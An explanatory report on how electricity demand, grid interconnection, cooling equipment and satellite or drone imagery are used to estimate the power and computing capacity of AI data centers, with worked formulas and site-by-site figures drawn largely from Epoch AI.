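# Power demand and grid connections as a signal of the size of AI data centers

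## Why does electricity use reveal the size of an AI data center?

A data center is a building, or a cluster of neighboring buildings, that holds computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. An AI data center uses chips designed for the arithmetic behind AI, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and in-house designs such as Google's TPUs. Companies use these sites for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both use a lot of electricity, and the largest sites can now draw as much as a mid-sized city.

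A large AI data center needs heavy equipment to bring in electricity and remove heat, and much of that equipment stands outdoors. Researchers without access to a company's records can therefore estimate how much power a site can draw, and from that how much computing it holds. Whether governments could use their say over new grid connections to set terms for AI development is a separate question.

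### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. For example, a 40-watt light bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*.

Data center power is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). A megawatt is one million watts. The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*. That averages 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt supplies a little over 800 homes. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, which is the output of a typical nuclear reactor according to *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (Mueller, 2021).

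Cables, transformers and chillers have to handle a site's busiest moment, so their size depends on power. The yearly total on an electricity bill measures energy. A site that can draw 100 MW and averages 70% of that uses about 613 gigawatt-hours in a year, the same as a 70 MW site that always runs at full power. Estimates of size start from the power a site can draw because the yearly total alone can't distinguish these two sites.

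### From the power plant to the chip

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress, divides the grid into three linked systems. Power plants generate the electricity, transmission lines carry it over long distances at more than 100 kilovolts, and distribution lines deliver it at lower voltage to most homes and businesses. Substations, which are yards of transformers and switches, change the voltage where needed, and a large data center nearly always has one nearby.

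A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region. PJM does this for more than 65 million people in the US mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, and ERCOT does it for about 90% of the demand in Texas. Some parts of the country, including the Southeast, have no regional operator, and the utilities there balance supply and demand themselves.

Interconnection is the process of connecting a new site to the grid. The industry calls any electricity customer, or the customer's demand, a load. A "large load" is one big enough to need its own study, often 75 MW or more. The US grid has spare capacity for most of the year, but demand peaks for a few hours on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights, so the utility checks whether it could still serve the new site then. If it couldn't, the site has to wait until someone builds more lines or power plants. Projects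 that have requested a connection and are waiting for study or approval make up the interconnection queue. New power plants also wait in queues, but grid operators generally count them separately from data centers.

Most data centers buy electricity from the local utility. The main alternative is behind-the-meter power, which a site generates itself and uses without passing it through the public grid's meter. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, attributes the spread of on-site gas generation to the shortage of grid connections. Many sites combine grid and on-site power. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was to start with gas turbines at the site and add a grid connection to grow.

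Companies also sign contracts with distant wind, solar or nuclear plants, but these contracts don't show how much power a site uses. The plant supplies the grid, the data center draws from the grid, and the contract only covers payment. For example, Microsoft's plans for its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, include a 250 MW solar project. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organization Epoch AI, explains that the solar power is there to match the site's gas power on paper, so the 250 MW doesn't show how much power the computers draw.

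Once the electricity reaches the site, it passes through a chain of equipment that lowers its voltage step by step and guards against interruptions. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put a loss on each link:

- The site's own distribution lines and transformers lose 2–3%.
- The uninterruptible power supply, which uses batteries to carry the load until the backup generators start, loses 2–4%.
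- The power supply in each server rack loses 4–6%.
- The voltage regulators beside the chips lose 8–12%.

Multiplied together, those figures mean that 15% to 23% of the electricity on this path turns to heat before it reaches the chips' circuits.

A data center's power figure depends heavily on where the power is measured, which press reports often leave out. IT power is the most that the servers, storage and network equipment can draw. Facility power is the most that the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and the power lost before it reaches the computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls the ratio of facility power to IT power the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness at full capacity), and values of 1.2 to 1.4 are common. Ordinary PUE, the figure in most corporate reports, is the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year.

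Epoch AI has worked out how the power divides at a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers and a peak PUE of 1.4. Of every 100 MW of facility power, about 41 MW go to the GPUs and another 30 MW to the equipment around them, such as ordinary processors and network switches, for a total of 71 MW of IT power. Cooling, electrical losses and lighting take the other 29 MW. At any site with a peak PUE of 1.4 or less, everything other than computing takes at most 29% of the power, so cooling alone can't take 40%. That commonly cited figure, which Lawson and colleagues also give, is typical of data centers in general.

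### Why the heat gives a site away

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, because its circuits resist the current. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) notes that most of this heat arises while the processors are doing useful work, so even a well-run site produces it. Nvidia publishes a thermal design power for each GPU, which it defines as both the most power the chip may draw in real use and the most heat the cooling system must be able to remove. For an H100, the chip used as the standard unit of AI computing, this figure is up to 700 watts.

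A megawatt of IT power produces very nearly a megawatt of heat, which the site has to remove for as long as the computers run. Operators can't cut back on cooling, because many chips slow down when they get too hot, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to prevent that.

AI makes the problem harder because its chips are packed close together to exchange data quickly, which large models need. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) gives 7–10 kilowatts as the power use of an ordinary server rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, with a footprint of about half a square meter, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts. The newer Vera Rubin version uses 190 to 230 kilowatts.

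Fans and air conditioning can't carry away that much heat from so small a space. Instead, a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a loop of water, which takes it out of the computer rooms. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) stresses that this process has to run continuously to keep the equipment within its temperature range. The heat then has to go into the open air. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water. Others use air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow outside air across their coils with rows of large fans. Both stand on the roof or beside the building, where an outside observer can see them.

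The power and cooling equipment of an AI data center reveals more about its size than the computers do. At 100 kilowatts each, 10,000 racks make up 1 GW of IT power. The racks themselves would cover about 5,000 square meters, less than one soccer field. Aisles and plumbing multiply that area several times, but the computers would still fit in a few large warehouses, which would look much like any others from above. The Stargate Abilene campus, by contrast, covers 3.5 square kilometers, more than 450 soccer fields. Not all of that land holds equipment, but the substations, chillers, generators and gas turbines on it are easy to see. The plans for one of the sites that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators for backup power alone.

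Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, doesn't quite fit because a project on the scale of AI development is much harder to hide. That seems right for sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, but less so for smaller ones, and a company could in principle spread the same chips over many modest buildings. A building's design can also make it harder to spot. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks grow hotter.

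### How large the sites are now

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. New York City's demand peaks at about 11 GW. The data center figures are capacity, and average draw is typically 60–80% of that because chips sit idle at times and equipment goes down for maintenance. For all 96 sites, the average would be roughly 12 to 16 GW, which is still more than the city's peak.

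The largest site by IT power in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene is third at 824 MW. The smallest sites are under 50 MW. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has been doubling about every ten months. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 14 in Texas, but the fifth largest, at 473 MW, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

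Power can be a loose proxy for computing capacity, as the top of this list shows. Colossus 2 draws less power than New Carlisle but has about a third more computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt. Estimating computing capacity therefore requires some knowledge of the chips as well as the power draw.

### Why outsiders want their own measure

Analysts count fans in satellite pictures of data centers because company announcements usually give the size of the finished project rather than its current capacity. Large sites open in stages over months or years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that companies do not always say when each stage will open. For example, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to eventually hold the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, but as of late 2025 it did not expect even the first phase to run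 before January 2028.

Some companies publish useful numbers. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in an annual report, and Elon Musk posts about the Colossus sites on social media. But companies choose what to release, and official statistics do not cover what they leave out. When the U.S. Energy Information Administration piloted a survey of energy use in data centers, it approached 50 facilities and got nine replies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawson and colleagues cite the lack of comprehensive consumption figures as one reason estimates of the industry's demand differ so much.

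Policymakers, investors and researchers have reason to want firmer estimates of data center size, since the amount of computing available to a company or country strongly affects whether it can build the most advanced models. Estimates based on power don't depend on anyone volunteering the information. However, an observer may know the size of a data center quite well and still not know who uses it or for what, because AI developers rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and the terms for any one site are often secret.

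### Seeing and stopping

Electricity use lets outsiders estimate the scale of AI computing, and control over the electricity supply may also let an authority stop that computing or set conditions on it. Being able to see power use doesn't imply being able to control AI through it, though people who write about AI and energy tend to conflate the two, reasoning that if AI needs power and power is visible, then whoever controls power controls AI. Electricity use is a useful signal to the extent that the estimates based on it are accurate. An authority can use electricity to control a data center only if the data center depends on the authority's consent and the authority has legal grounds to withhold it.

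Estimating a data center's power and controlling its supply are separate abilities. Epoch AI can estimate the power of the campus in Johor Bahru but has no say over its supply. A site that runs entirely on its own gas turbines is at least as visible from above as one on the grid, because the turbines add to the machinery outside, but no grid operator can stop it by refusing a connection. A utility can also keep a project waiting for years because the local lines are full, without knowing or caring whether the building would train AI models or store photos. Even when FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or reform how they connect data centers and other large users, its aims were to speed up connections and protect other customers' bills.

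## How is a figure in megawatts turned into an estimate of computing power?

The power available to a data center limits how many chips it can run, and the type of chip determines how much computing they do. Epoch AI combines the two in a chain of formulas that starts with the power of the whole site:

- IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)
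- H100e = number of chips × (speed of one chip ÷ speed of one H100)

H100e is short for H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as much arithmetic as the chips at the site. Analysts use it to compare sites with different hardware. An analyst who knows the IT power can start at the second formula, and one who knows the number of chips can start at the third.

### Where the factors come from

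The first formula takes out the electricity that goes to cooling, lighting and power conversion. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value for the site. Google's PUE for 2025 as a whole was only 1.09, but a site needs more power for cooling on hot summer days.

Epoch AI points out that companies announcing a "gigawatt campus" sometimes mean facility power. Treating that gigawatt as IT power overstates the computing power by 20% to 40%.

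The second formula divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it. A whole server draws about 1.5 times as much power as its AI chips alone, and other IT equipment adds another 14%, for a combined factor of 1.74. Both numbers come from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 design, and Epoch AI also consulted experts on the 14%. Epoch AI applies the same factor to chips from other companies, so the accuracy of its estimates for Google, Amazon and Huawei sites depends on how closely their servers resemble Nvidia's.

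In June 2026 Epoch AI used a company filing to estimate that the GPU servers at Colossus 2 in Memphis could draw at least 830 MW. Adding the 14% gives 946 MW, the IT power Epoch AI recorded for the site. Separate estimates based on the cooling equipment and the gas turbines came to about 850 MW and 900 MW respectively.

The third formula needs the chip's speed, which depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers, because most training of leading models uses them. Nvidia's data sheets usually give a speed that assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips calculations that involve zeros. Most leading training runs don't use it, so Epoch AI halves the published figure. For the H100, that turns 3.958 quadrillion operations per second into 1.979 quadrillion. An analyst who halved the figure for only one of the two chips would be wrong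 by a factor of two.

Nvidia's product names can cause an error of the same size. One GB200 superchip contains two B200 GPUs, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but it checks each case against other sources.

### A one-gigawatt example

Suppose a large cloud company builds a data center with 1,000 MW of facility power and fills it with GB200 NVL72 racks. Each B200 GPU in those racks has a thermal design power of 1.2 kilowatts.

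1. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the site has 1,000 ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW of IT power.
2. Each chip needs 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.09 kilowatts, so the site can run about 400,000 chips.
3. Nvidia's data sheet lists 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for the 72 GPUs in a rack, or 10 quadrillion each. Halving that for sparsity leaves 5 quadrillion, about 2.5 times the speed of an H100.
4. The site therefore has about 400,000 × 2.5 = 1.0 million H100e.

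At peak speed, one million H100e perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If the site averaged 35% of peak speed for 100 days, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. The 35% is an assumption, and the total is proportional to it.

Ostrovsky puts recent training runs for leading models at around 10²⁶ operations. On the same assumptions, the whole site could do that much in under two days. A company with such a site wouldn't necessarily train a new model every two days, because companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, and they also need chips to serve their users.

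Reasonable changes to the inputs move the result by about 15%. A peak PUE of 1.4 lowers it to about 860,000 H100e. Epoch AI also has a rougher rule, which multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get facility power and gives about 840,000 H100e for the example. Epoch AI used this rule to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW.

Stargate Abilene in Texas is almost the same size as the site in the example, with 824 MW of IT power. Most of its chips are B300s, the successor to the B200, and Epoch AI counts both as about 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 1,019,000 H100e, close to the result of the example. Abilene is a better test than most sites because Crusoe has published figures for it.

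For sites that have set a record for computing power, Epoch AI expects the true figure to fall within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time. For other sites, which are the majority, it widens the factor to 1.5, partly because less public information exists about them. If it estimated that one of these other sites had one million H100e, the 80% range would be about 670,000 to 1.5 million.

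### How much the chip type matters

The example assumed one of Nvidia's better chips. With 700-watt H100s and the same multiplier of 1.74, 833 MW would power about 680,000 chips. That is more chips than in the example, but they would provide only two-thirds of the computing power.

Differences between real sites are larger. The table includes Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, Lake Mariner in New York State (where Anthropic uses Google's TPUs), and two Huawei sites in China, Horinger and Wuhu. Colossus 2 has grown since June, and Epoch AI now estimates its power at 1,246 MW, more than New Carlisle's.

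| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Computing (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,395 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia GPUs | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
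| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Huawei Ascend, Nvidia H20 | 197 | 53,000 | 269 |

A megawatt at Lake Mariner supports about five times as much computing as a megawatt at Wuhu. New Carlisle can draw about a quarter more power than Abilene, but Abilene has about a quarter more computing.

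New Carlisle has a low ratio of H100e to megawatts because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of them were running there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the buildings that held them at 300,000 H100e and 398 MW, so each chip was equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100 and needed about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects the next phase, due in 2028, to use Trainium3 chips and add 928,000 H100e with 888 MW. That is about 1,050 H100e per MW, a third above the site's current ratio.

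Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2 and 5% of its computing power. Converting Horinger's megawatts at Abilene's ratio would give 210,000 H100e, more than two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate in *Huawei Horinger*.

Usually nobody outside the company knows exactly which chips a site holds. Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, assuming that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025. This works well for companies that mostly buy one kind of chip at a time, but less well for those that buy several kinds or spread their purchases over many sites.

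In early November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a site in Wuhu, in eastern China, held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Days later it revised the list to four kinds of chip, including 83,600 of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a public log of changes to the database, records that the site's estimated computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e with the change in chips. The estimate of its electrical power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

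Chips are even harder to predict for sites still under construction. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its forecast for a large site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. The log shows no change in the site's projected power. The forecast fell because Epoch AI now expects fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips there and about 200,000 of the older B300s.

When a site's chips are unknown, its power figure gives a range of possible computing power, and the range is narrower when the observer knows more about the owner. Someone who knows only that a site can draw 200 MW might estimate its computing power at anywhere from about 50,000 to 280,000 H100e. If the site belongs to a US company that buys mostly recent Nvidia GPUs, the range shrinks to about 230,000 to 250,000 H100e, not counting any error in the power figure.

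### Why computing has grown faster than power

The record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The record for computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Dividing the second rate by the first implies that each megawatt at the record sites supports about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier.

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A B200 draws about 1.7 times as much power as an H100 but does 2.5 times as many operations, which makes it about 1.5 times as efficient. A data center can therefore have the most computing power without being the largest in megawatts. In August 2024 Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest by both measures, with 237 MW and about 80,000 H100e. A month later Colossus 1 passed it in computing power, with about 100,000 H100e and only 139 MW. Papillion remained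 the largest in megawatts until February 2025.

How much faster computing power has grown than electrical power is uncertain. The electrical power trend rests on six record-setting events, two of which were expansions of New Carlisle that beat its own earlier record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates to reflect the errors in its estimates, most of the electrical power trends fell between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year. A similar test gave 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold for computing. The ranges overlap, but Nvidia's data sheets for successive chips give reason to expect computing to grow faster.

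The trends may also change. Epoch AI has identified three sites that should set power records in 2028, and each would have about half the power that the past trend predicts. It doesn't treat this as strong evidence of a slowdown, because construction dates are uncertain and the sample is small. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expected growth to return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion are finished. The later cut to the Cedar Rapids forecast makes that return less certain.

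As efficiency improves, any fixed rule for converting megawatts into chips or computing goes out of date. Colossus 1, which uses older Nvidia chips, has 812 H100e per MW. Applying that ratio to Abilene would give an estimate of about 670,000 H100e and miss a third of the computing there. But updating the ratio every year to match the newest Nvidia chips would overestimate the computing at older sites, which may keep the same hardware for years, and would overestimate it at Chinese sites by even more.

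The same problem would affect any law that defined a large AI data center in megawatts. If efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year, a new site just under the threshold could have twice the computing power of a similar site built about two years earlier. A company could also replace the chips in an old site and gain computing power without asking the utility for more electricity. A threshold in H100e or in operations per second would avoid this, but to apply it, an inspector would need to know which chips the site had.

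### What the conversion can't show

The formulas give the most computing that a site's power could support with a given type of chip. The site may have less, because a company can finish the power and cooling equipment before it fills the racks. To account for this when estimating the number of chips at Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of the buildings by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. Figures like that are rarely public.

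Chips aren't always busy, either. A site with 1.0 million H100e that are busy 70% of the time does about as much work as one with 700,000 that are always busy. Measurements of the site's electricity use would help estimate how busy its chips are, but the size of its equipment doesn't show this.

A total in H100e also doesn't show whether a company is training a model or serving users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a site can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several customers. Even a site with one customer may not use all its chips for a single training run. A company can also link several campuses for one run, but this is uncommon and has so far been done only for runs smaller than the largest ones. The 6 × 10²⁷ operations in the one-gigawatt example are therefore what a company could do if it used the whole site to train one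 model for 100 days.

H100e is also a better measure for training than for inference. It counts only 8-bit arithmetic, while inference often uses shorter numbers and depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory and exchange data. Two sites with the same H100e could therefore serve quite different numbers of users. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, but an observer still has to know which chip a site uses to apply it.

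Finally, a site's user can change while its power stays the same. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and produced its Grok 4 model there. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site had 340 MW of IT power both before and after the agreement, so an observer who tracked only electricity would have credited the computing to the wrong company. To estimate how much computing each developer uses, Epoch AI relies on developers' disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates, as well as its own research into individual sites.

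## What do satellite and aerial pictures show about a site's power?

Estimating a site's chip count from its power requires a power figure, which for many sites comes from counting cooling fans in satellite pictures. Epoch AI locates the site, works out when each building began to run, counts the cooling units on or beside it, and calculates how much heat those units could remove. Because the electricity turns to heat, their cooling capacity is a rough measure of how much power the site can draw.

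### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a commercial database, and then looks for it in satellite or aerial pictures. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned Google Earth for freshly cleared land and found large buildings there that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as an Amazon site and a Microsoft site they came across while looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

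From above, a data center is a big, flat-roofed box, much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three kinds of equipment around it:

- Cooling units, which are usually rectangular and have fans on top
- Backup generators, which stand in rows along the building and look like narrow boxes
- A substation, which in the United States is usually a gray yard with transformers and cables

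The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to read such pictures and avoid common mix-ups. A building the size of a data center with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Cooling towers have a few large round fan openings, while air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans. Gas turbines for a site's main power supply are bigger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. The guide draws most of these patterns from US sites and warns that they vary. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations may be indoors because of the heat, and a substation next to a data center can belong to something else.

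Cooling equipment is especially useful for telling AI data centers from ordinary ones. Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026) compared the roofs in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. In the South zone, cooling towers and chillers crowded the roofs. In the North zone, one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate because it had too little cooling for tightly packed AI servers.

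### What resolution each step needs

A picture's resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. A 5.5-meter cooling fan is smaller than one pixel at 10-meter resolution but spans about 18 pixels at 30-centimeter resolution.

| What the observer wants to see | Resolution needed | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, building outlines, roofs | 10 m | Sentinel-2 satellites (free) |
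| Cooling towers, generators, substations | 50 cm or finer | Commercial satellites, some Google Earth pictures |
| Small fans on air-cooled chillers | 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial satellite and aerial pictures |
| Heat from cooling and electrical equipment | About 3.5 m, in infrared | Thermal satellites |
| Exact type of equipment, seen from the side | A few centimeters | Drones and aircraft |

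Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent, sharp picture of one site can cost several thousand dollars. Google Earth offers sharp pictures for free, but users can't choose the dates.

Free satellite pictures are good enough to follow construction. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov measured greenness with Sentinel-2 images and found a detectable break when construction began at 19 sites. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a US policy group, ran a webinar on free and open-source tools that community groups can use for this kind of monitoring. These methods don't give a figure in megawatts, because that requires counting fans.

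### Automatic searches

A computer program could in principle check satellite pictures of every large building in a country. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published one that classifies such pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed its errors in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

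Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10 MW AI data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. That combination is unusual, because only 3% of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

The 10 MW boundary is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it comes from a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. A country has far more warehouses than data centers, so even a program that finds every large data center and has a low rate of false alarms would leave a long list of buildings to check by hand.

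*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of how well general-purpose image models recognize infrastructure from space, reports less encouraging results. The best model had an F1 score of 0.51 on data centers, and the best score on transmission substations was below 0.2. F1 combines the share of real data centers that a model finds with the share of the sites it flags that are data centers, so a model that found half of them and was right about half of the sites it flagged would score 0.5. These scores come from adding a simple classifier to a model trained for other purposes, so a program designed for the task might do better.

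The Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection mostly an idea for the future, and doubts that even a trained analyst could reliably find large data centers without some hint of their location. For now, pictures are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding new ones.

### Dating each building

Estimating a site's current power requires knowing which buildings are running. The Sentinel-2 satellites provide a new picture about every three days, clouds permitting, and a series of these pictures shows roughly when the land was bare, when the walls went up and when the roof was complete. Pictures sharp enough to show equipment are much less frequent.

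Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, Epoch AI waits to count the building as running until a picture or document shows the equipment in place.

Pictures can also show that a company's announcement was too optimistic. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said that its 100 MW site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in a picture from April 3, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its April announcement moved the end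 of the first phase to December 2026.

A building can look finished for months before it runs. Microsoft's first Fairwater building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, looked complete in pictures from January 28, 2026, but according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), Microsoft said it began operating on April 16. Anyone relying on the pictures alone would have counted 369 MW of IT power at the site 11 weeks early.

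At Horinger, where Huawei publishes less, Epoch AI looked for small signs of activity. Satellites usually record each color a moment apart, so a spinning fan blade is in a different place in each color and leaves colored ghosts in the picture. Evaporative cooling towers can also give off visible water vapor. Epoch AI combined these signs with evidence that construction had ended:

- **June 11, 2025:** Building 1 was structurally complete and some of its fans were moving. Epoch AI put the campus at 42 MW of IT power.
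- **March 5, 2026:** Vapor seemed to be rising from Building 1. Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane stood over it, so Epoch AI left the total unchanged.
- **May 12, 2026:** Building 4 had moving fans and cars parked in front of it. The total rose to 87 MW.
- **August 18, 2026:** Building 5 had moving fans, which brought the total to 170 MW.

Each building was running by the date given, but may have started earlier. Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025, so it could have started months before the June picture. Moving fans don't prove that the racks are full, because an operator may test the cooling system before then.

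### Thermal and drone pictures

Thermal cameras record the infrared light that warm objects give off, so they can show whether equipment is running. SynMax, an energy monitoring company, flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where a 50 MW building had a reported start date of October 2025. An ordinary picture would have shown the cooling units in place on the roof. But SynMax found that the roof was uniformly cold and concluded that the building was not yet running.

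Satellites can now do something similar. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 meters, in March 2026. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an earlier SatVu picture, at the same resolution, that shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards of a bitcoin-mining site. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* offers such pictures to investors who want to know when a site goes live. SatVu and SynMax are describing their own products, and neither example tests how often the method is wrong.

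Thermal pictures are better at showing that a site is running than at measuring its power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that satellites need two longer infrared wavelengths to measure the temperature of the sea surface, because comparing them corrects for distortion from water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 doesn't record those wavelengths, and the satellites that do have much coarser resolution. Calculating a data center's megawatts from a thermal picture would probably involve a similar problem. A picture also captures only one moment, when the site may be busier or quieter than usual.

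Drones can get close enough to identify equipment and can view it from the side. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) combines drone pictures with satellite pictures and a cooling estimate to estimate the site's IT power at 636 MW. However, drones and aircraft need access to the airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and a government that wanted to hide a data center could refuse it, while satellites need no permission.

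### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI turns the number of cooling units into IT power with this formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The main input for an air-cooled chiller is the number of fans. Epoch AI uses a separate model for cooling towers. Across its models, the inputs also include the type of cooling, the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit.

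The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity therefore falls between IT power and facility power. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.2, the overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so 100 MW of cooling would correspond to 83 to 100 MW of IT power.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a check on the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, which is 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

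144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kilowatts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the match confirms only the first part of the method. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 would give at least 175 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each building at only 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers in case some break down, or sized them for hotter chips in the future. An observer who counted the fans correctly but assumed that the computers needed all of that cooling would have estimated more than twice the building's IT power.

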